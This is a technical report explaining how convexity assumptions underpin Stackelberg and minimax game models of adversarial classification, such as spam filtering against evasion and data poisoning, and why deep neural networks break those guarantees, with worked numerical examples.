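# Why convexity requirements keep deep neural networks out of Stackelberg games of adversarial learning

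## The game between a learner and an adversary

A Stackelberg game of adversarial learning is a mathematical model with two players, a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses the parameters of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. The adversary alters the data that the classifier handles to serve its own ends. One player moves first, and the other sees that move before responding. The model is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which a dominant firm anticipates how a smaller rival will react. Machine-learning researchers adapted the idea around 2010 and solved the resulting games by assuming that certain loss functions were convex, a property defined below. Deep neural networks violate that assumption. It is less obvious how much of the analysis fails as a result, because different steps rely on convexity for different reasons.

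Email spam is the standard example. A provider trains a filter on past messages labeled "spam" or "legitimate". This training normally assumes that future messages will be statistically similar to past ones, but spammers have good reason to make them different. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes senders who design message templates to score low with current filters and then distribute them through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

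In their model, each player minimises an objective function. The learner's objective sums a loss over the messages, giving more weight to more serious errors (losing a customer's order is worse than delivering an advertisement), and adds a penalty on large parameters. The adversary's objective combines a loss that depends on how the filter scores the rewritten messages with a penalty that grows with the distance between each original message and its new version. Without that penalty, a spammer could turn every message into a harmless one that would pass the filter but no longer advertise anything.

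The learner's cost is $L(w, z)$ and the adversary's is $A(w, z)$, where $w$ is the filter's parameters and $z$ is the altered data. If $A = -L$, one player's loss is the other's gain and the game is zero-sum. Otherwise it is general-sum. A fraudster's profit does not equal the provider's loss, and Brückner and Scheffer argue that a learner who assumes it does prepares for an adversary more hostile than the real one. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, report from their own earlier work that a classifier trained against unrestricted attacks loses accuracy when the actual attacks are mild.

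### Who moves first

The leader commits to a move first, and the follower sees that move and responds. A best response is a move that is globally optimal for the follower given the leader's move, and there may be more than one.

The learner leads when it releases a filter and spammers probe it. They send test messages, watch which ones arrive, and work out roughly where the filter draws the line. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this an exploratory attack; another common name is evasion. The learner's problem is then

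$$\min_{w}\; L(w, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \in \arg\min_{z'} A(w, z'),$$

where "arg min" denotes the set of all minimisers, here the adversary's best responses to $w$.

The adversary leads when the data change before the learner trains. An attacker may tamper with the training set (a causative attack, or poisoning), or the spammers may simply have changed their style by the time the provider retrains. The two players swap places in the formula:

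$$\min_{z}\; A(w, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} L(w', z).$$

Both are bilevel problems, meaning optimisation problems with a second optimisation problem among their constraints. Brückner and Scheffer find the second order of play, in which the adversary moves first, unconvincing as a model of conflict, because the adversary reveals how the data will change before the learner commits, and the learner then solves an ordinary training problem on the changed data. Their objection is fair for evasion, but this order is natural when the adversary tampers with training data. A provider that retrains every week alternates between moving first and moving second.

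In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes its best move given that the follower will best-respond, and the follower makes that response. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and it suits games in which neither player sees the other's move beforehand. The two can differ even in very simple games. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, works through the original case of two firms that make the same good and share a market price. Suppose the price starts at 12 above the cost of production and drops by 1 for every unit that either firm makes. By Salas's formulas, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16 in the Nash equilibrium. If one firm leads, it makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 and earns 9. This second outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader would earn more by cutting back to 4.5 units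 if the follower stayed at 3. The leader earns more than in the Nash equilibrium because it commits to 6 units before the follower chooses.

Playing a Nash equilibrium also carries some risk for the learner. According to Brückner and Scheffer, it is optimal only if the adversary also plays its Nash strategy, the equilibrium is unique, and the adversary has no information about the filter before it generates its data. A spammer with a few test accounts violates the last condition. The Stackelberg model in which the learner moves first drops that condition, but assumes that the learner knows the adversary's costs well enough to predict its response.

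### When the follower is indifferent

Neither bilevel formula specifies which best response the follower picks when it has several, though the leader's cost may depend on that choice. For example, a spammer who cares only whether a message gets through may have two rewordings that take the same effort, one that narrowly passes the filter and one that passes with a very clean score. The spammer is indifferent between them, but the provider loses more from the second because its loss grows with the size of the error.

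When the follower has several best responses, the two usual conventions are the optimistic one, where it picks the response best for the leader, and the pessimistic one, where it picks the worst for the leader. Salas gives a small example in which this choice determines whether the leader has an optimal move. The leader picks a number $x$ to minimize $|x| + y$, and the follower picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $-xy$. The follower's only best response is $y = 0$ for negative $x$ and $y = 1$ for positive $x$. At $x = 0$ every $y$ is equally good for the follower, so the leader's objective could take any value from 0 to 1. An optimistic leader chooses $x = 0$ and gets 0. A pessimistic leader would get 1 there and does better with a small negative $x$ such as $-0.01$, but a negative $x$ closer to 0 is always better still, so no optimal move exists.

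The choice of convention depends on which player is the follower. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, suggest that optimism is reasonable when the learner follows, since a learner that retrains is not trying to harm anyone, and that pessimism is the safer assumption when the adversary follows. Brückner and Scheffer accordingly use the pessimistic convention in their game. This convention is harder to compute than the optimistic one. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe it as effectively a three-level task, because the leader must also search the follower's best responses for the most damaging one.

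The issue doesn't arise in a zero-sum game, because moves that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. It also doesn't arise when the follower's best response is unique, which is one reason the early papers worked to ensure uniqueness.

### Convex functions, kinks and flat spots

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. In symbols, for any points $a$ and $b$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

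$$f(ta + (1-t)b) \le t f(a) + (1-t) f(b).$$

The parabola $x^2$ is the standard example of a convex function. Between any two points on it, the curve lies below the straight line joining them. The most important consequence of convexity for optimisation is that every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, as *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows. Suppose $a$ is a local minimum and some distant point $b$ is lower. The straight line from $a$ to $b$ slopes downhill from its start, and the graph lies on or below that line, so points right next to $a$ are lower than $a$, and $a$ cannot be a local minimum.

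First-order conditions are the equations that characterise a stationary point, where the slope is zero. On the parabola, only the bottom satisfies them, but on other curves, points that are not minima can satisfy them too. The slope of $x^3$ is zero at the origin, where the curve briefly flattens before rising again. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) uses inflection points like this one to warn against assuming that a zero derivative means a minimum. A curve with two valleys of unequal depth has at least three stationary points, including the peak between the valleys and the bottom of the shallower one. If a function is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum.

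With constraints, the slope at a minimum need not be zero. The minimum of $x^2$ over $x \ge 1$ is at $x = 1$, where the slope is 2 and only the constraint prevents a lower value. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the zero-slope rule to such cases by balancing the slope against a term for the constraint. They are commonly used to simplify bilevel problems. Pujara and Sinha explain that if the follower's problem is convex and sufficiently regular, one can replace it with its KKT conditions, which turns the bilevel problem into a single-level one with some extra equations. The replacement is exact only because, under convexity, a point satisfies the KKT conditions if and only if it is a best response.

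Loss functions in machine learning often have corners. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is $\max(0, 1 - m)$, where the margin $m$ is the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$. The loss falls with slope $-1$ until it reaches zero at $m = 1$, and stays at zero for larger $m$. It is convex but has no derivative at the corner, so a subgradient takes the derivative's place. A subgradient is the slope of a line that touches a convex function at a point and never rises above it. At the corner of the hinge loss, every slope from $-1$ to $0$ is a subgradient. This follows from a rule in lecture slides by Boyd that where two smooth convex functions are equal, the subgradients of their maximum fill the segment between their gradients. The first-order condition for a minimum also extends to subgradients. According to a theorem in *Introduction to Machine Learning*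 (2024), a point minimises a convex function exactly when zero is a subgradient there, as it is for the hinge loss at $m = 1$.

The hinge loss also shows that a convex function can have more than one minimiser. It has no local minimum that isn't global, but every $m$ from 1 upwards minimises it. Strict convexity rules out multiple minimisers. A function is strictly convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph lies strictly below the line joining them, as it does for $x^2$.

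In the game of Liu and Chawla, where the adversary leads, the learner's loss must be "convex and sub-differentiable". If the loss is defined for all parameter values, "sub-differentiable" only makes explicit that it may have kinks. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) explains that a convex function that is finite on the whole space has a subgradient at every point, and that a function with a subgradient at every point is convex. Exceptions arise only at the edge of a restricted domain. For example, $-\sqrt{x}$, defined for $x \ge 0$, is convex but infinitely steep at zero, so no line of finite slope fits under it there.

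### Convex in the output, the weights or the input

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result. A widely used choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{relu}(a) = \max(0, a)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network with two layers of ReLUs and a final linear layer has the form

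$$f(x) = W_3\,\mathrm{relu}(W_2\,\mathrm{relu}(W_1 x)).$$

Stacking layers can make a deep ReLU network non-convex. Each ReLU is a convex function, but later layers multiply the results of earlier ones by weights that are often negative, and multiplying a convex function by a negative number makes it concave. The ReLU's corner at zero is not the obstacle, since the hinge loss also has a corner, at 1, and is convex.

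A loss can be convex in the classifier's output (its score), in the weights, which the learner chooses, or in the input, which the adversary chooses. People often conflate these properties, which does little harm for a linear classifier because a loss that is convex in the score is also convex in the weights and, separately, in the input. The score $w \cdot x$ is linear in $w$ when $x$ is fixed and linear in $x$ when $w$ is fixed, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. The same holds for the adversary's loss if it too is convex in the score. In a zero-sum game it typically isn't, because the adversary's loss is the negative of the learner's, and the negative of a convex function is convex only if the function is a straight line.

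Squared error and the other usual losses are convex in a neural network's output, but this does not make the training objective convex in the weights. Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, assumes a loss that is convex in the output and concludes that, because of this non-convexity in the weights, gradient descent (repeated small steps downhill) is not guaranteed to find the global minimum.

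Two weights are enough to see it. Take the network $f(x) = v \cdot \mathrm{relu}(u \cdot x)$, a single training example with $x = 1$ and target 1, and squared error. The loss is

$$\big(v \cdot \mathrm{relu}(u) - 1\big)^2.$$

At $(u, v) = (2, 0.5)$ and at $(0.5, 2)$, the output is 1 and the loss is 0. Halfway between them, at $(1.25, 1.25)$, the output is 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.32. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function never rises above the straight line joining two points on its graph. Convexity fails because of a symmetry in the weights. Doubling the first weight and halving the second does not change what the network computes, so the settings with zero loss lie along the curve $uv = 1$, and the minimisers of a convex function can never form a bent curve.

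Removing the ReLU would not make the loss convex, because all the numbers in the example are positive and the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Balduzzi notes more generally that even networks with only linear layers are not convex in their weights. The ReLU adds a separate problem by making the loss flat wherever $u$ is negative. The output there is 0 and the loss is 1, and small changes to either weight change neither. The slope is therefore zero in every direction, so the first-order conditions hold even though the network has learned nothing.

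Neural networks still often train well in practice. Balduzzi cites work by Choromanska and colleagues suggesting that most of their local optima have error rates reasonably close to the best possible. Such an optimum may be good enough for a spam filter, but an equilibrium requires a best response, which has to be globally optimal. A leader who plans for one reply may fare quite differently against another that is nearly as good for the follower.

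The adversary's problem can also be nonconvex. With the weights fixed, a network's score can rise and fall many times as the input varies, so a cost that is convex in the score need not be convex in the message that the spammer rewrites. Which of these failures matters depends on who leads, whose problem the method replaces with its first-order conditions, and what the method is meant to guarantee. A game with a neural network can be well defined and even have an equilibrium, but there is no longer a guarantee that the response is unique, that the reformulation is correct, or that the algorithm finds the equilibrium. The rest of this report covers which kind of convexity each analysis uses, where the analysis fails for a network, and what each proposed extension recovers and gives up.

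## The requirement as first stated: the adversary moves first

Games in which the adversary leads did not require convexity at first. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) illustrates one such game with malware that sends spam from infected computers. A detector raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a set number of emails per day. The malware's author can send fewer emails to avoid detection, but then earns less from each machine. The detector's owner can lower the threshold, but then too many legitimate machines trigger the alarm. At some point neither side gains by changing anything, and the detector's error rate at that point indicates whether it is worth deploying.

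In the formal game, the adversary picks a transformation $T$ of the "bad" objects, and the learner observes the result and fits the best classifier of its chosen type. The adversary's payoff $W(T)$ is the expected profit from bad objects that get past that retrained classifier, so the adversary chooses $T$ by anticipating the learner's reaction. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues note that a best transformation exists if $W$ is continuous and the set of transformations is compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded. Neither condition involves convexity.

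They also partly answer Brückner and Scheffer's complaint that this order of play makes the adversary reveal too much. The learner chooses the type of classifier and the attributes it monitors before the game starts, and tunes only the parameters afterwards. On this reading, the game describes routine retraining and helps the learner decide which attributes are worth monitoring.

### Searching without convexity

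The equilibrium is hard to compute because $W(T)$ has no usable formula in most cases, so Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimate $W(T)$ by sampling. For each candidate $T$, they draw a sample of transformed bad objects, retrain the classifier, and average the profit over the sample, counting the profit from any object the classifier catches as zero. To choose among candidates, they propose simulated annealing, a random search that always accepts an improvement. To escape local maxima, it also sometimes accepts a worse candidate, with a probability that shrinks over time.

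This works with any type of classifier, but it is slow because the search tries a few hundred candidates at each stage and retrains the classifier for each one. The convergence proof they cite covers only finite sets of candidates, so for continuous transformations they suggest a fine grid. A grid with ten values for each of twenty attributes already has $10^{20}$ points. Their first simulations had only one attribute, so they could search a grid exhaustively and avoid the computing time of annealing.

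Those simulations do show, through their equilibria, that an attribute that is easy to fake may separate the classes almost perfectly today and be nearly worthless later. Good objects have an attribute centred on 5 and bad objects have one centred on 1, and 35% of objects are bad. Before any manipulation, the classifier's error rate is 0.22%. The adversary can multiply the attribute of its objects by a constant, and each undetected object earns it 1 minus a penalty for every unit the attribute has moved. Without the penalty, even the best retrained classifier misses a significant share of the bad objects. Once the penalty reaches about 0.2 per unit, the adversary's equilibrium profit is close to zero, and raising the penalty further makes little difference.

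Liu and Chawla also used random search in their first game, published in 2009. In 2010 they replaced it with a sequence of optimisation problems, which introduced the convexity requirement.

### The game with convex losses

Liu and Chawla's learner is a linear classifier that minimises a regularised loss. With $n$ training examples $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, it solves

$$\min_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i,\, w\cdot x_i) + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 .$$

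The first term is the average loss, and $\lambda_w$ sets the weight of the penalty on large parameters. Liu and Chawla allow any loss $\ell$ that is convex and sub-differentiable. These include the hinge loss and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which falls smoothly towards zero as the margin $m$ grows.

The adversary shifts the data. It adds a vector $\alpha$ to the examples it controls, and pays a cost of $\lambda_\alpha\|\alpha\|^2$ for doing so. If $x_i^{\alpha}$ denotes an example after the shift, the whole game is

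$$\max_\alpha \min_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i,\, w\cdot x_i^{\alpha}) + \lambda_w\|w\|^2 - \lambda_\alpha\|\alpha\|^2 .$$

The adversary maximises this expression and the learner minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. The shifting cost does not depend on $w$, so it does not affect the retraining. The weight penalty does not affect an adversary that takes $w$ as fixed, but it does affect one that really leads, because a shift changes the retrained $w$. The formula then counts any increase in the learner's penalty as a gain for the adversary, though a spammer has no obvious reason to care about that penalty.

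The algorithm starts with a classifier trained on the original data. The adversary finds the shift that maximises the expression against that classifier, the learner retrains on the shifted data, and the two steps repeat. Each player responds to the other's last observed move. In the max-min formula, the adversary chooses $\alpha$ knowing that the learner will retrain, but in the algorithm it treats the current classifier as permanent. In this respect, Kantarcıoğlu's random search is closer to a Stackelberg game than the faster algorithm that replaced it.

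### What convexity does for the learner

For a fixed shift, the learner's problem is convex in $w$, as it is for any linear classifier with a convex loss, so retraining can reach a global minimum. The penalty is also strictly convex, so there is exactly one minimiser.

The learner's best response is therefore unique and computable. This matters to an adversary that leads because the optimistic and pessimistic conventions coincide, and each shift has a single value that standard software can calculate. These properties are not guaranteed when the retrained model is a neural network, although Chivukula, Yang and colleagues later built a game of this family around one in *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*.

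### From max-min to a Nash equilibrium

Liu and Chawla set up a Stackelberg game but describe its solution as a Nash equilibrium. These generally differ, as the example of the two competing firms showed, so treating them as the same needs justification. In a zero-sum game, the justification comes from a minimax theorem, which gives conditions under which the order of play makes no difference.

Let $J(w,\alpha)$ be the quantity that the learner minimises by choosing $w$ and the adversary maximises by choosing $\alpha$. The outcome is $\max_\alpha\min_w J$ if the adversary leads and $\min_w\max_\alpha J$ if the learner leads. The first can never exceed the second, as Rockafellar notes in a paper on saddle points, because moving second is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game. A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of moves where $w$ minimises $J$ given $\alpha$ and $\alpha$ maximises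 $J$ given $w$. If one exists, the two values are equal, and each player's move in it is also optimal when that player leads.

*On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) gives the best-known sufficient conditions. Each player must choose from a convex set, and at least one of the sets must be compact. The function must be quasi-convex in the minimiser's move, meaning that for any given level, the moves that keep the function at or below it form a convex set. In one dimension, this rules out a hump between two valleys but allows some non-convex functions, such as $\sqrt{|x|}$. The function must also be quasi-concave in the maximiser's move, the mirror-image condition, which rules out a dip between two peaks. Finally, it must satisfy a weak form of continuity in each player's move.

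Sion gives an example showing that the continuity condition cannot simply be dropped. Both players pick a number between 0 and 1. The payoff to the maximiser is 0 if its number is below one half and the minimiser picks 0, or if its number is at least one half and the minimiser picks 1. Otherwise the payoff is 1. A minimiser who moves second can always hold the payoff to 0, and a maximiser who moves second can always get 1. The payoff jumps, as it would in a spam game that only counted the messages that get through, and a convex loss avoids those jumps.

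Neither the weights nor the shift has a limit in Liu and Chawla's game, but this lack of compactness is not an obstacle. A proposition in *Existence of Saddle points*, lecture notes from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, replaces boundedness with growth conditions for functions that are convex in one variable and concave in the other. For some fixed move by the maximiser, the function must go to $+\infty$ as the minimiser's move grows, and for some fixed move by the minimiser, it must go to $-\infty$ as the maximiser's move grows. Liu and Chawla's game meets both conditions. With no shift, the weight penalty sends the function to $+\infty$ as the weights grow. With $w=0$, the shift has no effect on the loss, so the adversary's penalty sends the function to $-\infty$ as the shift grows.

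That leaves concavity in the shift, and the requirement on the loss does not supply it.

### Is the adversary's problem concave?

The adversary maximises a loss minus a quadratic cost. With a linear classifier, a loss that is convex in the score is also convex in the shift, whereas maximisation calls for a concave payoff. Subtracting the cost makes the payoff concave only if the cost has greater curvature than the loss everywhere.

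With the logistic loss, the payoff is concave if the weights are small enough. The second derivative of the loss is at most 1/4, and moving the data one unit in any direction changes the score by at most $\|w\|$, so the average loss has a curvature of at most $\|w\|^2/4$ in the shift. Liu and Chawla set $\lambda_\alpha = 1/2$, which gives the cost a curvature of 1 in every direction. The payoff is therefore concave whenever $\|w\|\le 2$. For larger weights, whether it is concave depends on the data.

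A strong enough weight penalty keeps the learner in the safe range. The classifier $w=0$ has an average logistic loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the adversary does. A retrained classifier's loss and penalty can't add up to more than that, so its penalty $\lambda_w\|w\|^2$ is at most 0.69. If $\lambda_w$ is at least 0.174, its norm is at most 2. Restricting the learner to weights of that size then excludes none of its best responses, so the minimax argument applies and the game has a Nash equilibrium. With $\lambda_w = 0.01$, the same reasoning only limits the norm to 8.3, which is too loose to guarantee the safe range. The claim is therefore right for a version of the game with heavy regularisation and a smooth loss, but convexity alone would not be enough.

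The hinge loss has no such safe range. At its corner the slope changes abruptly, so there is a point where it bends upwards infinitely sharply, and no quadratic cost can make up for that. Take a single spam message with one feature, $x=1.2$ and $y=1$, and a classifier with $w=1$. The message has a margin of 1.2 and causes no loss. The adversary's payoff from a shift $\alpha$, leaving out the weight penalty because it is constant, is

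$$\max(0,\,-0.2-\alpha) - \tfrac12\alpha^2 .$$

Doing nothing gives a payoff of 0. A shift of $-0.2$ brings the message to the corner, where the adversary has gained nothing at a cost of 0.02, so the payoff is $-0.02$. A shift of $-1$ causes a loss of 0.8 at a cost of 0.5, for a payoff of 0.3. The payoff has two peaks with a dip between them, so it is not even quasi-concave, and Sion's weaker condition fails too. An adversary that searched in small steps from 0 would stay there and wrongly conclude that the message was best left alone.

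A large data set weakens this effect, because each example contributes only $1/n$ of the average and the corners fall in different places, so the average can look nearly smooth. But a support vector machine tends to leave some messages just beyond the margin, and if many sit there, their corners add up again.

### A hinge-loss game with no equilibrium

Two peaks against one particular classifier do not prove that the game lacks an equilibrium. To see what can happen, add a weight penalty with $\lambda_w = 1/2$ and keep the single message. The players now fight over

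$$J(w,\alpha) = \max\big(0,\,1-w(x+\alpha)\big) + \tfrac12 w^2 - \tfrac12\alpha^2 .$$

With $x=1.2$, the game has a Nash equilibrium at $w=0.6$ and $\alpha=-0.6$, where $J$ is 0.64. The two-peaked payoff at $w=1$ does not prevent this equilibrium because the learner does not end up at $w=1$. Concavity is sufficient but not necessary for a saddle point. *Minimax Theorems for Possibly Nonconvex Functions* (Thieu and Yen, 2025) proves three theorems that guarantee saddle points under other conditions.

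With $x=2$ the game no longer has an equilibrium, even though the classifier is linear and the loss fully meets Liu and Chawla's requirement. If the learner leads, its best weight is about 0.586, and $J$ is 0.172. If the adversary leads and anticipates the retraining, its best shift is about $-0.16$, and $J$ is 0.135. Because $J$ depends on who moves first, no pair of moves is stable.

Alternating responses in this game go round in a circle, if the cost of each shift is measured from the original message:

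| Learner's weight | Adversary's best response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | shift by $-0.5$ | causes a loss of 0.25 at a cost of 0.125 |
| 0.667 | no shift | the best damaging shift causes a loss of 0.11 at a cost of 0.22 |
| 0.5 | shift by $-0.5$ | the learner has retrained on the unshifted message |

The learner solves its own problem perfectly in every round. Once the attack no longer benefits the adversary, the adversary drops it, the learner loosens its defense, and the attack becomes worthwhile again. Stopping the loop after some number of rounds would leave the players in one of these positions, neither of which is an equilibrium.

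The circle also shows what the adversary loses by not anticipating the learner's retraining. If it had to commit to a shift before the learner retrained, not shifting would be worth 0.125 to it and a shift of $-0.5$ would be worth 0.097. A shift of $-0.16$ would be worth 0.135, but the alternating adversary never tries it. That 0.135 consists entirely of the learner's weight penalty, however, because the retrained classifier has no hinge loss left. This is the oddity in the formula noted above, and it makes the max-min value a doubtful measure of what a spammer wants.

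Alternation can fail even when an equilibrium exists, as it does in the game with $x=1.2$. Training on the original message gives a weight of 0.833, the adversary responds with a shift of $-0.833$, and retraining gives a weight of 0.367. The adversary then reduces its shift to $-0.367$, retraining brings the weight back to 0.833, and the cycle repeats forever, with the weight alternating between values on either side of the equilibrium at 0.6. This happens because each player overreacts to the other's last move. The two peaks are not the cause, since $J$ is smooth, convex in the weight and concave in the shift in the region where these moves take place. Convexity and concavity guarantee that each step is solved correctly and that an equilibrium exists, but alternating full best responses needs further conditions to converge to it.

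### What the experiments can support

Liu and Chawla tested their method on synthetic data, spam and images of digits. They report that the equilibrium classifiers are more robust when someone manipulates the data afterwards. This result is useful to practitioners, but it is little evidence that the algorithm found an equilibrium, because a classifier trained on shifted data can resist shifts without being part of one. In the game with $x=2$, the weight of 0.667 makes every attack unprofitable, while the weight of 0.5 from ordinary training does not. But 0.667 is still not an equilibrium weight, because a learner facing no attack would prefer 0.5.

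So the method can still be worth using in practice if the theory fails, but its result can no longer be read as a prediction of where the contest between spammer and filter will end. That prediction was the reason Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues gave for computing equilibria.

### Convexity for both players in a zero-sum game

Brückner and Scheffer pointed out in 2011 that the two players' losses in a zero-sum game can both be convex only if they are linear, and they call a linear loss inappropriate. With a linear loss, the learner can reduce its total loss without limit by scoring an easy message ever more confidently, which could cancel out its errors on difficult ones.

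Their remark concerns the losses, but the adversary's full objective also includes the cost of changing the data. The logistic game with small weights is an exception because this cost is strong enough to make the adversary's whole problem well behaved, even though its loss alone is not. A condition on the type of loss cannot guarantee this, because it depends on numbers such as the size of the weights.

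For the zero-sum case, Brückner and Scheffer return to the original problem instead of using their main theorem. They use gradient descent to minimise the learner's loss under the worst transformation of each message, solving the adversary's maximisation again at every step. With the hinge loss, this reduces to an existing method, the support vector machine for invariances. However, they require the worst transformation to be unique for every $w$. The game with $x=2$ violates this condition at the learner's best weight, 0.586, where leaving the message alone and shifting it by $-0.586$ give the adversary the same payoff. The optimum lies at this tie because a smaller weight would make the attack worthwhile for the adversary, while a larger one would increase the learner's penalty for protection it does not need.

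## When the learner moves first: a linear classifier and a convex adversary

In Liu and Chawla's game, the learner moved last, and a convex loss made its retraining reliable. If the learner moves first instead, the adversary's problem needs a unique, computable solution.

Brückner and Scheffer call this version the Stackelberg prediction game. The usual method of replacing the adversary's problem with its KKT conditions is unreliable here. Limits on which messages the adversary can write generally make its response a non-smooth function of the filter's weights, so standard methods may fail to reach even a local optimum. Brückner and Scheffer's theorem covers a special case in which the adversary's problem has no constraints.

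### One equation per message

The filter turns each message $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, and computes the score $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A positive score means spam. The feature map $\phi$ stays fixed, and the learner chooses only the weights $w$. The adversary stands for all senders, legitimate ones included, and rewrites message $i$ so that its features become $u_i$. If all messages count equally, the adversary minimises

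$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big( a(w\cdot u_i) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|u_i-\phi(x_i)\|^2 \Big).$$

Here $a$ is the adversary's loss, which typically rises with the score because the classifier blocks high-scoring messages, and $\rho$ sets the adversary's penalty for changing a message. The learner minimises its own average loss $\ell(w\cdot u_i, y_i)$ plus the regularisation term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. The theorem assumes that $a$ is convex in the score and has a continuous derivative.

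The derivation begins by treating the features, rather than the message, as the adversary's move. This is valid only if every point in feature space is the feature vector of some message (surjectivity). Several messages may share the same features, but the filter scores them identically, so the adversary's choice among them makes no difference to the learner.

Convexity comes in next. The score is linear in $u_i$, so a loss that is convex in the score is also convex in $u_i$. The squared distance is strictly convex and grows in every direction. Their sum therefore has exactly one minimiser, and the adversary has exactly one best response in feature space. Because the problem is convex and unconstrained, that response is the only point where the slope is zero:

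$$a'(w\cdot u_i)\,w + \rho\,(u_i-\phi(x_i)) = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $u_i = \phi(x_i)+\tau_i w$, where $\tau_i = -a'(w\cdot u_i)/\rho$. The adversary moves every message along the direction of $w$, because a sideways move would cost something without changing the score. The new score is $w\cdot\phi(x_i)+\tau_i\|w\|^2$, so a single equation determines $\tau_i$:

$$\tau_i = -\frac{1}{\rho}\,a'\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+\tau_i\|w\|^2\big).$$

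It has exactly one solution. The left side rises with $\tau_i$, while the right side never does, because the slope of a convex function never decreases. One number per message thus replaces a feature vector that, in one of Brückner and Scheffer's email collections, has 541,713 entries. The learner's problem becomes

$$\min_{w,\,\tau}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\; y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

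subject to those $n$ equations. Any global solution of this single-level problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The simplest case is an adversary with the linear loss $a(s)=s$, whose slope is always 1. Take $w=(1,2)$, a message with features $(3,1)$, and $\rho=10$. Then $\tau=-0.1$, the adversary changes the features to $(3,1)-0.1\,(1,2)=(2.9,\,0.8)$, and the score falls from 5 to 4.5. This reduces the adversary's loss by 0.5, while the penalty for changing the message is 0.25.

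With a linear loss, every message's score falls by the same 0.5, even if the message would already get through. The logistic loss $a(s)=\log(1+e^s)$ is more realistic because it flattens out for messages well below the decision boundary. With the same weights and penalty for changing a message, a score of 5 drops by 0.49, a score of 0, on the boundary, drops by 0.22, and a score of $-5$ drops by only 0.003.

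If the linear learner uses the hinge loss, its problem becomes that of a known method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. This method requires a margin of $1+\kappa$ for spam and $1-\kappa$ for legitimate mail, where $\kappa=\|w\|^2/\rho$. In the example above, $\kappa$ is 0.5. As changing messages becomes harder, $\kappa$ shrinks to zero and the method becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

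### What the theorem requires of each player

The convexity requirement falls on the adversary's loss. To see what happens without it, suppose a spammer cares mainly about whether a message gets through. Its loss might be $a(s)=40/(1+e^{-s})$, which is close to 40 for blocked messages and close to 0 for delivered ones. This loss is smooth, but it is not convex. Keep $w=(1,2)$ and $\rho=10$, and take a message that scores 4.2. The equation for $\tau$ now has three solutions:

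| New score | Adversary's total cost | What the point is |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 39.3 | a local minimum |
| 1.85 | 40.1 | a local maximum |
| $-0.5$ | 37.2 | the best response |

The spammer's best response gets the message past the filter. But any $\tau$ that satisfies the equation is feasible in the single-level problem, so the solver picks the one that is best for the learner, here the one with a score of 3.75. The learner would release the filter believing that it still catches this message. Without convexity, the reformulation, already hard to solve, also describes a different game, in which the adversary chooses a poor response when that helps the learner.

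The theorem does not require the learner's loss to be convex. Brückner and Scheffer need it to be twice continuously differentiable so that they can apply sequential quadratic programming, a standard method that solves a series of quadratic approximations. The adversary's loss must be three times continuously differentiable. Even then, they promise only a point that satisfies the KKT conditions, because the single-level problem is generally not convex.

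Convex losses for both players do not remove this limitation. Consider a single legitimate message whose only feature is 0, an adversary with linear loss and $\rho=10$, and a learner with logistic loss and $\lambda=0.01$. The learner minimises

$$\log\big(1+e^{-0.1w^2}\big)+0.005\,w^2.$$

At $w=0$ the value is 0.69 and the slope is zero, so a solver that started there would stop at once, even though the point is a local maximum. The minima are at about $w=5.4$ and $w=-5.4$, where the value is 0.20. The legitimate sender also wants a low score, and a large weight of either sign lets it move its message well clear of the boundary. In this linear-loss case, the terms for spam are convex in $w$, so the nonconvexity comes entirely from the legitimate senders, who cooperate with the filter.

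With a linear classifier and a convex adversary, the adversary's response is unique and the reformulation is correct, but the general solver may not find the equilibrium.

### Kernels and feature maps

The boundary between messages can be non-linear even when the score is linear in the features, because $\phi$ can be non-linear. Brückner and Scheffer extend their result to kernels, functions $k(x,x')$ that measure how similar two messages are and equal the inner product of their feature vectors. They write the weights as a combination of the training messages' features, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i\phi(x_i)$. The scores and $\|w\|^2$ then depend on the features only through the kernel, so the learner can optimise over the $\alpha_i$ and $\tau_i$ without computing $\phi$. Recovering the altered messages would still require $\phi$ and its inverse, but the learner only needs the filter.

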